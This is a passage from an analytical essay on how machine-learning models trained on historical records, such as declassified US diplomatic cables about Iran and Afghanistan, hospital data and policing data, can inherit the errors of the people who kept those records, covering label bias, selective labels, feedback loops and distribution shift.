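The team then checked how well the points predicted the historians' choices. It scored each test with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cables that the historians chose) with recall (the share of chosen cables that received a flag):

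F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The officials' labels scored 0.86 out of a possible 1 when the test had equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables. The score fell to 0.33 with fifty unchosen cables for every chosen one, and to 0.05 on the whole archive.

Next the team trained a model on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested it on those from 1979. The model was a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and it could use both the text of a cable and its labels. The team called it a "simulated ideal chronicler", after an observer imagined by the philosopher Arthur Danto who knew everything that had happened up to the present. Danto argued that even this observer could not say which events were historic, because that depends partly on what happens next.

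| Result on the 1979 cables | Officials' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged, and later chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen, but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2% | 14% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |

The model did better than the labels on every line, yet most of its flags were still wrong because the cables historians chose were so rare. Historians passed over 321,486 cables from 1979, about 1,914 for every one they chose. The model wrongly flagged only about one in 1,860 of the cables they passed over, but that was enough to produce six false alarms for each hit.

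A flag from the model multiplied the odds that a cable was historic by about 300, from 1 to 1,914 up to roughly 1 to 6. In a sample with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, more than 99 per cent of the same model's flags at the same threshold would have been correct. Overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the Foreign Office researcher who predicted every year that there would be no war. The model classified 99.90 per cent of the cables correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have managed 99.95 per cent.

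Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. Risi and colleagues read all 173 and found that 83 concerned the same subjects as the hits, such as the talks between Egypt and Israel. The historians had probably printed a few cables on each subject and left out the rest. Counting the 83 as correct would raise the model's F1 from 0.14 to 0.24. The misses are harder to excuse or fix. The model gave one of its lowest scores to a cable that was part of a review of the State Department's ban on hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and administrative, and historians chose it because of what later happened to gay rights.

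The most interesting result for the inheritance claim is that the labels and the model found different cables. The labels picked out 17 of the chosen cables and the model picked out 27, but only three were in both groups. Selecting by label favoured secret and urgent cables, while the model gave more weight to topic. It ranked a cable from Baghdad called "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 per cent, although the cable had no urgency marking and had gone to a wide readership. A model trained on an institution's records therefore need not copy the institution's priorities, provided that it learns from someone else's judgement of what mattered. Here that judgement came from historians who knew how the decade had ended, so nobody could have trained this model in 1979.

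A historic cable may also report something important that has just happened rather than warn of something to come. The study is a better guide to how hard it is to search for rare documents than to how many warnings the archive contains.

### Iran before the revolution

The Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was a close American ally. An American and British operation had restored him to power in 1953. Public discontent was visible by the summer of 1977. Deadly protests began in Qom in January 1978, and the Shah declared martial law in September. He left the country on 16 January 1979, and a government under Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had just returned from exile, took over the next month.

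American officials had not expected this. In May 1977 the State Department judged that the Shah was stronger at home than ever before in his rule, and a few months later the CIA expected no radical change in Iranian politics in the near future. The American ambassador, William Sullivan, waited until 9 November 1978 to send a cable called "Thinking the Unthinkable", which discussed what might follow the Shah.

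Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021), in *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution*, found that officials at American posts in Iran reported the protests but did not stress how serious the situation was until it was too late, while officials in Washington were distracted by other events. They studied the cables to and from those posts using close reading, traffic analysis, which tracks how much officials write about a subject and when, and sentiment analysis, which estimates the tone of the words. They sorted the cables by tags and keywords and used statistical tests to look for changes over time.

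The embassy's cables described the protests without alarm. An AI advisor that summarised them faithfully in 1978 would have passed on that calm tone. One that ignored the tone and tracked the protests might have noticed they were spreading, but it would still have needed a reason to think they threatened the Shah. Earlier cables had reported student unrest in 1973 and 1976, and nothing had come of it.

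Traffic analysis has its own weakness as a source of warning, because diplomats mostly write about events after they happen. In *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents*, Gao, Goetz and colleagues (2017) calculated the share of the cables that carried each country or subject tag on each day. They fitted a line made of flat steps to each series and looked for "bursts", stretches in which the share stayed above its usual level. They scored each burst by how much better the steps explained the data than the usual level did.

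Most of the large bursts matched famous events, but they rarely started before them. In *Machine Made History*, an account of this method by History Lab, a research group at Columbia University, the burst for the October 1973 war starts on 7 October, the day after Egypt and Syria attacked. The burst for Cyprus starts and peaks on the day Turkey invaded. But one burst for South Vietnam starts early, in January 1975, two days before the loss of a province and almost four months before the fall of Saigon.

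The two biggest bursts came from clerical habits rather than events. One came from visa cables, which archivists had apparently stopped keeping, and the other from a transport tag that diplomats had overused and then largely dropped. People who knew how the State Department filed its papers recognised this, but a model that had only the counts would have ranked both bursts above the Yom Kippur War.

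*Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), an internal CIA review written four months after the revolution, found no case in which the agency's analysts had overlooked a substantial body of data. The analysts had on the whole been more pessimistic than the embassy, but they had written mostly about the latest events and had usually presented a single view. Nobody had made a sustained study of whether the Shah was able and willing to follow a coherent course, how deep the opposition went or whether its factions could work together. Jervis later worked on the computational study too, so it and the review are not fully independent.

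The review opens with a remark by the Shah, which it attributes to a cable from Tehran of 8 May 1978: "Either we are doing something wrong or else the protesters are all crazy". He added that there were a great many of them. In hindsight the remark is a striking signal, but at the time it could equally have come from a confident ruler thinking aloud.

American files probably contained little about the Shah's opponents. According to Open Briefing, American intelligence officers in Iran dealt mostly with the Shah's court and had little contact with ordinary Iranians, let alone the opposition. The CIA's analysis centre had four full-time specialists on the country. Better access might not have been enough. Asinovskiy, in *A Priest does not consider the toppling of the Shah*, found that Soviet leaders and their intelligence service were as surprised by the revolution as their Western counterparts.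 Either the revolution was very hard to foresee from any government's files, or the two rival governments both overestimated the Shah's strength.

### Afghanistan, and a search for unusual cables

In Afghanistan, communists seized power in April 1978 and soon faced a rebellion in the countryside. Parts of the Afghan army joined an uprising in the city of Herat in March 1979. In September the president, Noor Mohammed Taraki, lost a power struggle with his deputy, Hafizullah Amin, whom Moscow disliked. Taraki died the following month. More than 30,000 Soviet troops invaded on Christmas Eve.

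Former American officials disagree about whether the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was an intelligence failure. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that hardly any crisis had been foreseen as far ahead as the growing Soviet involvement. Douglas MacEachin, another CIA veteran, called it a failure because the size of the invasion surprised policymakers. Gates acknowledged that analysts had expected Moscow to intervene gradually. The Soviet leaders decided to invade only in December, so a cable from that summer could describe only the pressure on them.

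Kern and colleagues tested the First Law on both countries. They collected cables from 1973 up to each crisis and removed duplicates and unreadable cables, which left 14,202 on Afghanistan and 31,326 on Iran. For comparison, they treated the quiet years up to the mid-1970s as a period of intelligence success. They reasoned that if the law were a useful guide, the signals before a failure should differ from those in the quiet years.

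They first used a language model to turn each cable into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Cables with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if worded differently. To find possible signals, they divided the cables into overlapping 90-day periods and looked for outliers, meaning cables that did not fit into any group from the same period. Because the result depends on how strict the search is, they tried nine settings and kept the cables that were outliers under at least three.

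To test whether someone could have pieced the warnings together from the cables, the study averaged the cables' embeddings for each 30-day period and measured how widely the cables were spread around that average. An abrupt change in either measure counted as a turning point. The study compared the periods by eye and ran no significance tests, because nobody can say on which date success ended and failure began.

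The outliers did not cluster before the crises. If anything, they were slightly more common in the first half of the period. One from Paris in 1978 reported an Iranian's claim that Khomeini was getting weapons from Libya. Others, from 1973 and 1976, described student protests that led nowhere. Many of the late outliers on Afghanistan were wrongly optimistic about Soviet restraint.

Turning points became more frequent as the crises approached. Under every setting, the Afghan cables changed around the end of 1976 and again about a year later, with more changes towards 1979. The Iranian cables had between four and eight turning points, depending on the setting, and noticeable shifts began in late 1977. But none of these changes was much larger than earlier ones that were not followed by any notable event.

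This is weaker evidence against the First Law than Kern and colleagues suggest. How unusual a cable is does not show whether it is a warning. One of the strongest outliers was about trade in dried apricots, and once most cables from Tehran describe protests, another cable about protests will not stand out, however serious its contents. Strictly speaking, the law is only that signals exist before failures, so finding just as many odd cables in quiet years does not contradict it. The finding does make the law less useful, because an analyst at the time has to tell quiet years from those that lead to a failure.

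The label "success" is also doubtful. Cables from 1974 and 1975 described instability under Mohammed Daoud, then Afghanistan's leader, and growing Soviet influence over his army. Kern and colleagues treat the decision not to raise an alarm as reasonable because Daoud's government did not collapse in the mid-1970s. But it collapsed in April 1978, when the communists took over and Daoud died. Whether the cables count as signal or noise depends on how many years may pass between a warning and the event.

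### Are failures inevitable?

These studies bear on an older argument about whether anyone could prevent such surprises. Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable, for reasons that apply even to careful analysts. Evidence about another government's intentions is usually ambiguous. Analysts have to rely on assumptions, and sooner or later one will be wrong. Reforms tend to reduce one kind of error by increasing another. An agency that always assumes the worst will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will eventually stop listening. Betts thought that agencies could improve a little and that governments should prepare to be surprised anyway.

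The political scientist Erik Dahl replied in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that people who study only failures cannot learn what makes a warning work. He compared failures with successes and concluded that general warnings of danger are fairly common and seldom lead to action. Successful warnings were specific and tactical, and reached leaders willing to act on them. His examples include the Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor. Navy codebreakers worked out where Japan would strike next, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to send his aircraft carriers there.

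Betts and Dahl are closer than this suggests. Betts never claimed that every warning must fail, so a few successes do not refute him. Dahl's approach works only when there is something specific to discover, and there may not be if the attacker has told almost nobody or has not yet decided. They disagree mainly about where to look for improvement. Dahl's account makes a stronger case for collecting precise evidence and winning leaders' trust than for interpreting the general picture better.

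Risi and colleagues' results mostly support Betts. Searching for rare events produces many false alarms, and lowering the threshold to catch more events produces even more. The team thought that a model adjusted to miss less could find over 80 per cent of the historians' choices, but with extra false alarms. If it had to flag 1 per cent of the 1979 cables to do so (an invented figure), someone would need to read about 3,200 cables to find 134 of those choices. That list might help a historian, but it would be too long for an official with an hour to spare. Still, the trained model had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the labels, so better analysis can sometimes reduce both.

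Iran fits Dahl's theory awkwardly, because a revolution has no attack plan for a spy to steal. The theory's second condition, that leaders be receptive, seems relevant, since Connelly and colleagues found that Washington was distracted. But the leaders' inattention cannot explain the whole failure. *Policy Perception and Misperception*, an article on American policy towards the revolution, describes intelligence as severely lacking from the summer of 1977 until the autumn of 1978. For most of that time, even a receptive president would have had little intelligence to act on. When Sullivan's bleak cable arrived in November, decision makers lacked the attention or the means to do much about it.

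In the Afghan case, there was a general warning, but the specific one was missing or late, roughly as Dahl would expect. Leaders were not very receptive either. Stansfield Turner, then director of the CIA, recalled that Afghanistan had not been high on the foreign policy agenda. The embeddings add little to this because, as Kern and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot separate tactical from strategic indicators. They found a steady flow of ambiguous reports, which is closer to Betts's picture of an analyst's work.

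### What the cables leave out

Diplomatic cables are also a poor place to look for the kind of warning that Dahl considers most effective. Intercepted messages and reports from secret agents are more likely to give the time and place of an attack than diplomats' reports on conversations, newspapers and trade are. Finding no specific warning in the cables therefore doesn't show that the government had none. History Lab's *Database Guide* lists 935,716 CIA records and 5,011 of the president's daily intelligence briefs alongside more than three million State Department files. Researchers could widen the search to these, but they would still see only what officials had agreed to release.

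Even the State Department's files have large gaps. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) examined them in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* while training a program to recognise classified cables. The collection contains nothing marked Top Secret, and for 410,539 cables the government has released the labels but withheld the text. The withheld cables were no more likely than the released ones to have been secret, because reviewers withheld many to protect personal information.

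A smaller but more worrying gap consists of another 128,026 cables that have labels but no text in the database, although archivists had meant to keep them. The State Department lost some of the text while moving files between computer systems and deliberately deleted some of it. Of the secret cables, 22 per cent are missing, compared with 6.5 per cent of unclassified and lightly restricted ones. Almost no cables survive electronically from the first half of December 1975, when President Ford and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met Indonesia's ruler, Suharto, and accepted his plan to conquer East Timor. Historians know what they said because a paper copy of the record survived, but a model that had only the electronic files would have an error message in its place.

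Gaps like these matter for the studies of Iran. Kern and colleagues had to discard 31 per cent of the Iranian cables they collected, compared with 9 per cent of the Afghan ones. Some of the discarded cables were only duplicates, but if those without text were the more secret ones, the remaining files would make the embassy's reporting look more routine than it was.

Other information is missing because diplomats wrote little about it. Souza and colleagues measured the share of cables from 1977 and 1978 that mentioned human rights. It was 5.96 per cent for ten Latin American countries and 0.85 per cent for Iran and eight other countries in and around the Middle East. Yet Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, considered the two regions about equally repressive, with average scores of 4.5 for Latin America and 4.7 for the Middle East on a scale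 where 7 is worst. The diplomats wrote least about repression where Washington and Moscow were competing hardest for allies. A model that estimated repression from how often these cables mentioned it would have rated the Shah's Iran and its neighbours as far freer than Latin America.

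## How does a model learn the errors of the people who kept the records?

A model can learn an institution's errors even from complete and well-kept files, because training treats whatever the files record as the right answer. The recorded answer may be somebody's judgement, or there may be no answer for cases that nobody examined. The institution may also have acted on a warning and so changed what happened next. If the institution then uses the model's predictions to decide where to look, the model's errors will affect the next set of records too.

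The best evidence on these problems comes from hospitals, police forces and a newspaper, where researchers can sometimes establish the truth independently of the records. None of it comes from intelligence work, so it shows how a faulty record can mislead a model but not how often intelligence records do.

### When the right answer is somebody's opinion

Machine-learning researchers call the answer attached to a training example its label. In an intelligence archive, the label on a report of troop movements may be an analyst's conclusion that the troops were on an exercise. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what analysts would conclude, so its predictions are useful only to the extent that the analysts were right.

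Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the danger was real in 20 of 100 similar cases but analysts recorded it in only 5. Measured against the analysts' labels, a model that gave every case the true probability of 20 per cent would have an average logarithmic penalty of about 0.29, while one that gave every case 5 per cent would have a penalty of about 0.20. Training would therefore push the model towards 5 per cent. More files of the same kind would not correct the error, and the usual test on cases held back from training would not reveal it, because the same analysts labelled those cases too.

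American hospitals had this problem in the 2010s with a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the most complex health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care. Costs are easy to look up and usually higher for sicker people. At the same level of health, however, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients', probably because Black patients had worse access to care, trusted doctors less or received different treatment.

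The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but it was much less fair as a guide to illness. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Removing this difference would have raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The program did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data could not have solved the problem.

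Changing the label removed most of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a new label that combined health and cost reduced it by 84 per cent. Some bias may remain even with the new label, because a count of chronic conditions depends partly on diagnoses, and people with poor access to care get fewer diagnoses.

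Doctors saw patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, so they could have corrected the program's errors, but they corrected very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9 per cent if they had chosen those whom a health-based model rated sickest. Officials who review an AI advisor's output may likewise miss most of its errors.

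Labels also determine which categories a model can use. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) studied a program that assigns topics to news stories. It had been trained on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and their topic labels. One of those labels, "blacks", was attached to 22,332 articles. The team changed words in stories to see which ones affected the program's score for this topic, and found that "racial" and "racism" raised it.

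The program therefore worked partly as an unreliable detector of stories about racism. It gave the topic "blacks" to a Fox News story about discrimination against Asian Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic, mainly because the story contained the word "racism". A similar story from CNN scored too low to get the label. The newspaper had labels for Asian Americans, but they were too rare to be included in the 600 topics the program learned. Another Fox News story, about fundraising by Black Lives Matter, scored only 0.02 out of 1 because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", which was not in use when the training articles were written.

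Bhargava and colleagues picked these recent stories by hand, and there were only eight, so they show how the program can fail but not how often. The missing Asian American topics are the closest parallel to intelligence work. If an agency rarely used a category, a model trained on the agency's labels may never learn that category and will put new cases in the closest one it did learn.

### When nobody looked

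Selective labels are a different problem, because the recorded outcomes can all be correct. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. A model trained on released defendants learns only from people whom judges considered safe enough to release. The American photographs of Cuba in September 1962 were similarly selective because the planes avoided the areas with missiles.

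An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. An agency is looking for secret facilities at 1,000 sites. Half the sites are military bases and half are farms, and 10 per cent of each group hide a facility. The inspectors suspect the bases, so they visit 80 per cent of them and only 4 per cent of the farms. They never miss a facility at a site they visit.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
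| Sites | 500 | 500 |
| Hidden facilities | 50 | 50 |
| Sites visited | 400 | 20 |
| Facilities found | 40 | 2 |
| Apparent rate if unvisited sites count as empty | 8% | 0.4% |
| Rate among visited sites | 10% | 10% |
| Facilities not found | 10 | 48 |

If a clerk files the unvisited sites as empty, bases appear to be twenty times as dangerous as farms. A model trained on this file will learn the twentyfold difference, and the model will seem accurate when tested on other cases from the same file. If the agency then divides its next 420 visits in proportion to the apparent rates, it will again send inspectors to 400 bases and 20 farms. The data now seem to support the inspectors' original suspicion, which was wrong. Of the 58 facilities they have not found, 48 are on farms.

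Filing the unvisited sites as unknown removes the false difference, because the model then learns only from visited sites and estimates a rate of 10 per cent for both types. Someone who knows how often inspectors visited each type can also estimate the totals by dividing the finds by the chance of a visit, which gives 40/0.8 = 50 facilities on bases and 2/0.04 = 50 on farms. The estimate for farms is much less certain because it depends on only 20 visits. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 30 per cent for farms and from 7 to 13 per cent for bases.

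Even these figures assume that the inspectors chose farms roughly at random. For the uninspected farms, 10 per cent would be too high if the inspectors went only where they had a tip-off, and too low if guilty farmers were better at keeping them away. Without any assumption about how the inspectors chose, we can conclude only that between 2 and 482 of the 500 farms (0.4 to 96.4 per cent) have a facility.

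*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for recovering an exact answer from records like these. Among cases that look alike in the record, the choice of which to examine must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being examined. Intelligence officers would often violate both conditions, because they act on tips and hunches that never reach the database and may not look at all at places they consider harmless.

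Standard statistical corrections often fail here even if the record contains everything the decision makers knew, according to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. They propose using expert judgement to make up for some of the missing outcomes where experts are consistent. That may work for doctors whose shared judgement is usually right. It would be risky in an intelligence archive, because American and Israeli analysts were also consistent about Egypt in 1973, but they were wrong.

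Checking some cases at random is safer. Insurers learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that they investigate suspicious claims most often but occasionally check those with low scores. This usually means spending time on claims that are probably honest. In the invented example, random checks would waste no time, because a visit to a randomly chosen farm is as likely to find a facility as a visit to a base.

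Researchers can rarely measure what a real record has missed, because that requires examining people or places that nobody had reason to examine. UK Biobank, a large British health study, tested the blood of every participant who enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor thought they needed it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared these tests with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Of the people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19 per cent had no record of the condition. The figure was 32 per cent for chronic kidney disease and 62 per cent for anaemia.

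The team then trained models on the same information about each patient, using recorded diagnoses as the labels for one model and blood test results for another. Each model selected 10 per cent of the people without a diagnosis for a doctor to test. The model trained on diagnoses found 26 per cent fewer people with results in the diabetes range than the one trained on blood tests, 23 per cent fewer for kidney disease and 29 per cent fewer for anaemia. This comparison is close to the ideal test of inheritance described earlier.

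A model that inherits a blind spot can still be much better than no model. To find one person with anaemia, a doctor would need to test 33 people chosen at random, 15 chosen by the model trained on the slanted record of diagnoses, or 11 chosen by the model trained on blood tests.

For diabetes, the extra cases were all among non-white participants. The model trained on blood tests found 89 per cent of the undiagnosed cases in this group, compared with 32 per cent for the model trained on diagnoses, but it selected 74 per cent of the group for testing. Some of the extra cases may be due to a flaw in the test, which can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people than in others with the same blood sugar. Jeong and colleagues also note that one abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and that a doctor may reasonably leave a borderline one unrecorded. But doctors often failed to record clearer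 cases too. After a second abnormal reading for anaemia at least three months after the first, only 24 per cent of patients had a diagnosis or treatment on record within a year.

Later diagnoses did not always make up for the missed ones. The team trained another model to predict who would receive a diagnosis in the next five years. For anaemia, it was the best of the models at predicting later diagnoses and the worst at identifying who already had low haemoglobin, so anyone who judged the models by later diagnoses would have picked the wrong one. For diabetes, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute for the blood test, because doctors recorded 81 per cent of the missed cases within five years, compared with 31 per cent for anaemia.

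Intelligence agencies probably have both kinds of problem. They learn of an invasion within hours, so a record of invasions should have few gaps. But a weapons programme can stay hidden for years, as Iraq's nuclear programme did before the Gulf War. In such cases, testing models against an agency's later assessments would favour the model that best predicts what the agency will come to believe.

### When somebody prevented the harm

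A record can also mislead when it is complete and every outcome in it is true. In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the programs learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why this was true in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they did better than the average patient. A hospital that followed the rule and sent asthmatics home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

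The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, but the researchers considered them too dangerous to use on patients. Although the researchers could have corrected the asthma error, they had no way to find out what other similar errors the networks had learned, so they chose a simpler model whose workings they could read.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project on 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate score for nearly every fact about a patient, so a doctor can inspect and change each score. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risk scores to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received faster or more intensive care, but had not confirmed it. On this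 data, the readable model was slightly more accurate than the others they tried, so they did not have to give up accuracy to find the errors.

Intelligence agencies also respond differently to their most alarming reports, which changes the outcomes they record. Suppose an agency receives 100 alarming reports and 100 mild ones. If it did nothing, attacks would follow 50 of the alarming reports and 10 of the mild ones. It acts only on the alarming reports and prevents nine in ten of the attacks that would have followed them. The record will then contain 5 attacks after alarming reports and 10 after mild ones, so a model trained on it will learn that alarming reports are half as dangerous as mild ones. If officials believe the model and stop acting on alarming reports, they should expect 50 attacks after the next 100 of them.

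The model in this example has correctly estimated how often an attack follows an alarming report when the agency responds as usual, but the official needs to know how often an attack would follow if the agency did nothing. The right estimate depends on the decision. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk, makes this point about the asthma rule. An insurer predicting deaths under normal care could reasonably use the rule, but a doctor deciding whom to admit could not.

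Recording what the agency did about each report would help only if it sometimes responded differently to similar reports. If it acts on every alarming report, the files contain no cases that show what happens when it doesn't. No agency would ignore half its alarms to find out, just as doctors would not send asthmatics home at random. The dispute over Israel's alarm in the spring of 1973 shows how hard it is to work out afterwards what would have happened without a response.

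The hospital data also had gaps, like the unvisited sites. If staff had not taken a measurement, or assumed it was normal, the database often contained a zero. About 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The model gave lower risk scores to people who had not had one particular blood test, probably because doctors did not order it for patients who looked healthy. A missing value can therefore be useful evidence about what an expert thought, but it stops being useful if the doctors start relying on the model to decide whom to test.

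### When predictions decide where to look

Police forces in several American cities have sent patrols to places where software predicted crime. The crimes those patrols find then enter the data for the next prediction. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what this might do in Oakland, California, by running the city's drug crime records through the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product. The algorithm would have directed police to Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. When the simulation added extra arrests in the targeted areas, the imbalance grew. The Markup (2021) notes that this was a simulation and did not use predictions that any police force had received.

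*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mathematical model, an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning a police officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the crime record, and their proportions determine how likely each area is to be patrolled.

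If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never discovers this. Each area's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With 40 red balls and 2 black ones at the start, as in the record from the inspection example, area A would end up with about 95 per cent of the patrols on average, the same as its earlier share of visits. If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent.

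The runaway loop can take a very long time to develop. A rough calculation from the same model suggests that, if the two areas started level, the area with the 11 per cent rate would not receive nine-tenths of the patrols until the other area's crime record had grown to about 3.5 billion times its starting size. With rates this close, the starting record matters far more than the loop. The loop is faster when the rates differ more and when the model discards old data. In one simulation, which used drug-use estimates for two Oakland areas, the model discarded 1 per cent of its records each day. The busier area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but its share approached 100 per cent over 1,000 simulated days.

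Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the data no matter where the police are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect the true rates, the formula in the paper gives the busier area about 60 per cent of the patrols, which is close to the correct share. The strength of the loop therefore depends largely on whether the record includes a source that collects data regardless of the predictions. For an intelligence agency, that source might be an ally's reporting or a satellite that photographs every area on a fixed schedule.

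The other remedy is to give less weight to discoveries in places that people search more often. If police go to one area 90 per cent of the time, the program should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there, and only 10 per cent of those from the area they rarely visit. In the simulations, this brought each area's share of patrols back to about the right level. But this correction requires knowing how often the police visited each area. American analysts studying Iraq in 2002 could not have made it, because they did not know how much satellite coverage had grown.

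In a more reassuring field trial, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps of 20 small areas to patrol between November 2011 and January 2013. An algorithm chose the areas on randomly selected days and a human analyst chose them on the others, without the officers knowing which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two sets of days in the proportions of Black, Latino and White people arrested. Arrests were about twice as high in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but so was crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

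This is better evidence about real policing than a simulation, but its scope is narrower. The algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report, while the Oakland study used drug crimes, which police mostly discover. The trial also alternated the two kinds of map from day to day, so it could not show how relying on one of them for years would affect the data. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that finding the algorithm no more biased than the analysts does not show that either was fair. The Markup describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

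*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares predictive software with the older method of hot spots policing, which sends officers where past crimes were most common. The study simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Both methods produced feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might be worse in the long run. In some versions the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the error depended on the local data, so it could not have been predicted from another city's results.

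Semsar and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá, in which the data came only from victims' reports. The models still predicted too few hot spots in districts where people were less likely to report crimes. An independent source can therefore have its own blind spots, and an ally's intelligence service may share some of the agency's.

In 1973, Israel's intelligence chief left extra collection measures unused, which limited the evidence that could have corrected his judgment. An AI advisor that ranked targets for collection could repeat that mistake many times a day, and each time the lack of new evidence would seem to confirm its ranking.

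## What happens when the world stops resembling the record?

A model can learn from complete and accurate files and still give bad advice, because the world may have changed since officials wrote them. Anyone who forecasts from the past assumes some past patterns will continue. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that if nothing stayed the same between the training cases and the new ones, a model could not learn the task. The harm from a change depends on which part of the old pattern it breaks.

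### Changes in the evidence and changes in its meaning

Let X stand for the evidence about a case, such as troop movements, and Y for the outcome, such as an attack. The probability of each combination of evidence and outcome is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

where P(X) is how common the evidence is and P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given that evidence. Distribution shift means that P(X, Y) differs between the cases a model learned from and the cases it meets in use, so at least one of the two factors has changed.

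Researchers call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift. A rival that used to hold military exercises in summer might start holding them in winter too. If a winter exercise is as harmless as a summer one, the old files are still correct, but a model that has seen few winter exercises may misjudge them, and more examples from winter would help.

Concept shift, a change in P(Y | X), is more dangerous because the evidence looks familiar. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so a model trained in one state can be wrong about an identical household in another. More data from the first state would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

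In tabular data, the relationship between recorded facts and outcomes often changes because the tables leave out things that affect the outcome, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Suppose, with invented numbers, that secure rulers attack after 2 per cent of their mobilisations and threatened rulers after 30 per cent, but the files do not record how secure a ruler was. If secure rulers ordered 95 per cent of past mobilisations, a model will learn an attack rate of 3.4 per cent. If threatened rulers order half of the new ones, the true rate is 16 per cent, almost five times as high, even though neither kind of ruler has changed behaviour.

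Reddy and colleagues show that when a hidden cause affects both the evidence and the outcome, a change in that cause can alter P(X), P(Y) and the link between X and Y together. They also found that models did better in new settings when they could use signs of the hidden cause, even signs that did not themselves influence the outcome. In the invented example, frequent changes of army commanders might be a sign that a ruler feels threatened.

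### Why average accuracy hides a shortcut

A model is most exposed to concept shift when it has learned a spurious correlation. Researchers often study this with photographs because they can control which cue goes with which answer. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) put pictures of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

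A neural network that learns to recognise water will get most of these pictures right, so training rewards it for using the background. It can then memorise the few exceptions. The team's network classified every training picture correctly and scored 97.3 per cent on new pictures with the same mixture of birds and backgrounds, which would normally count as a success.

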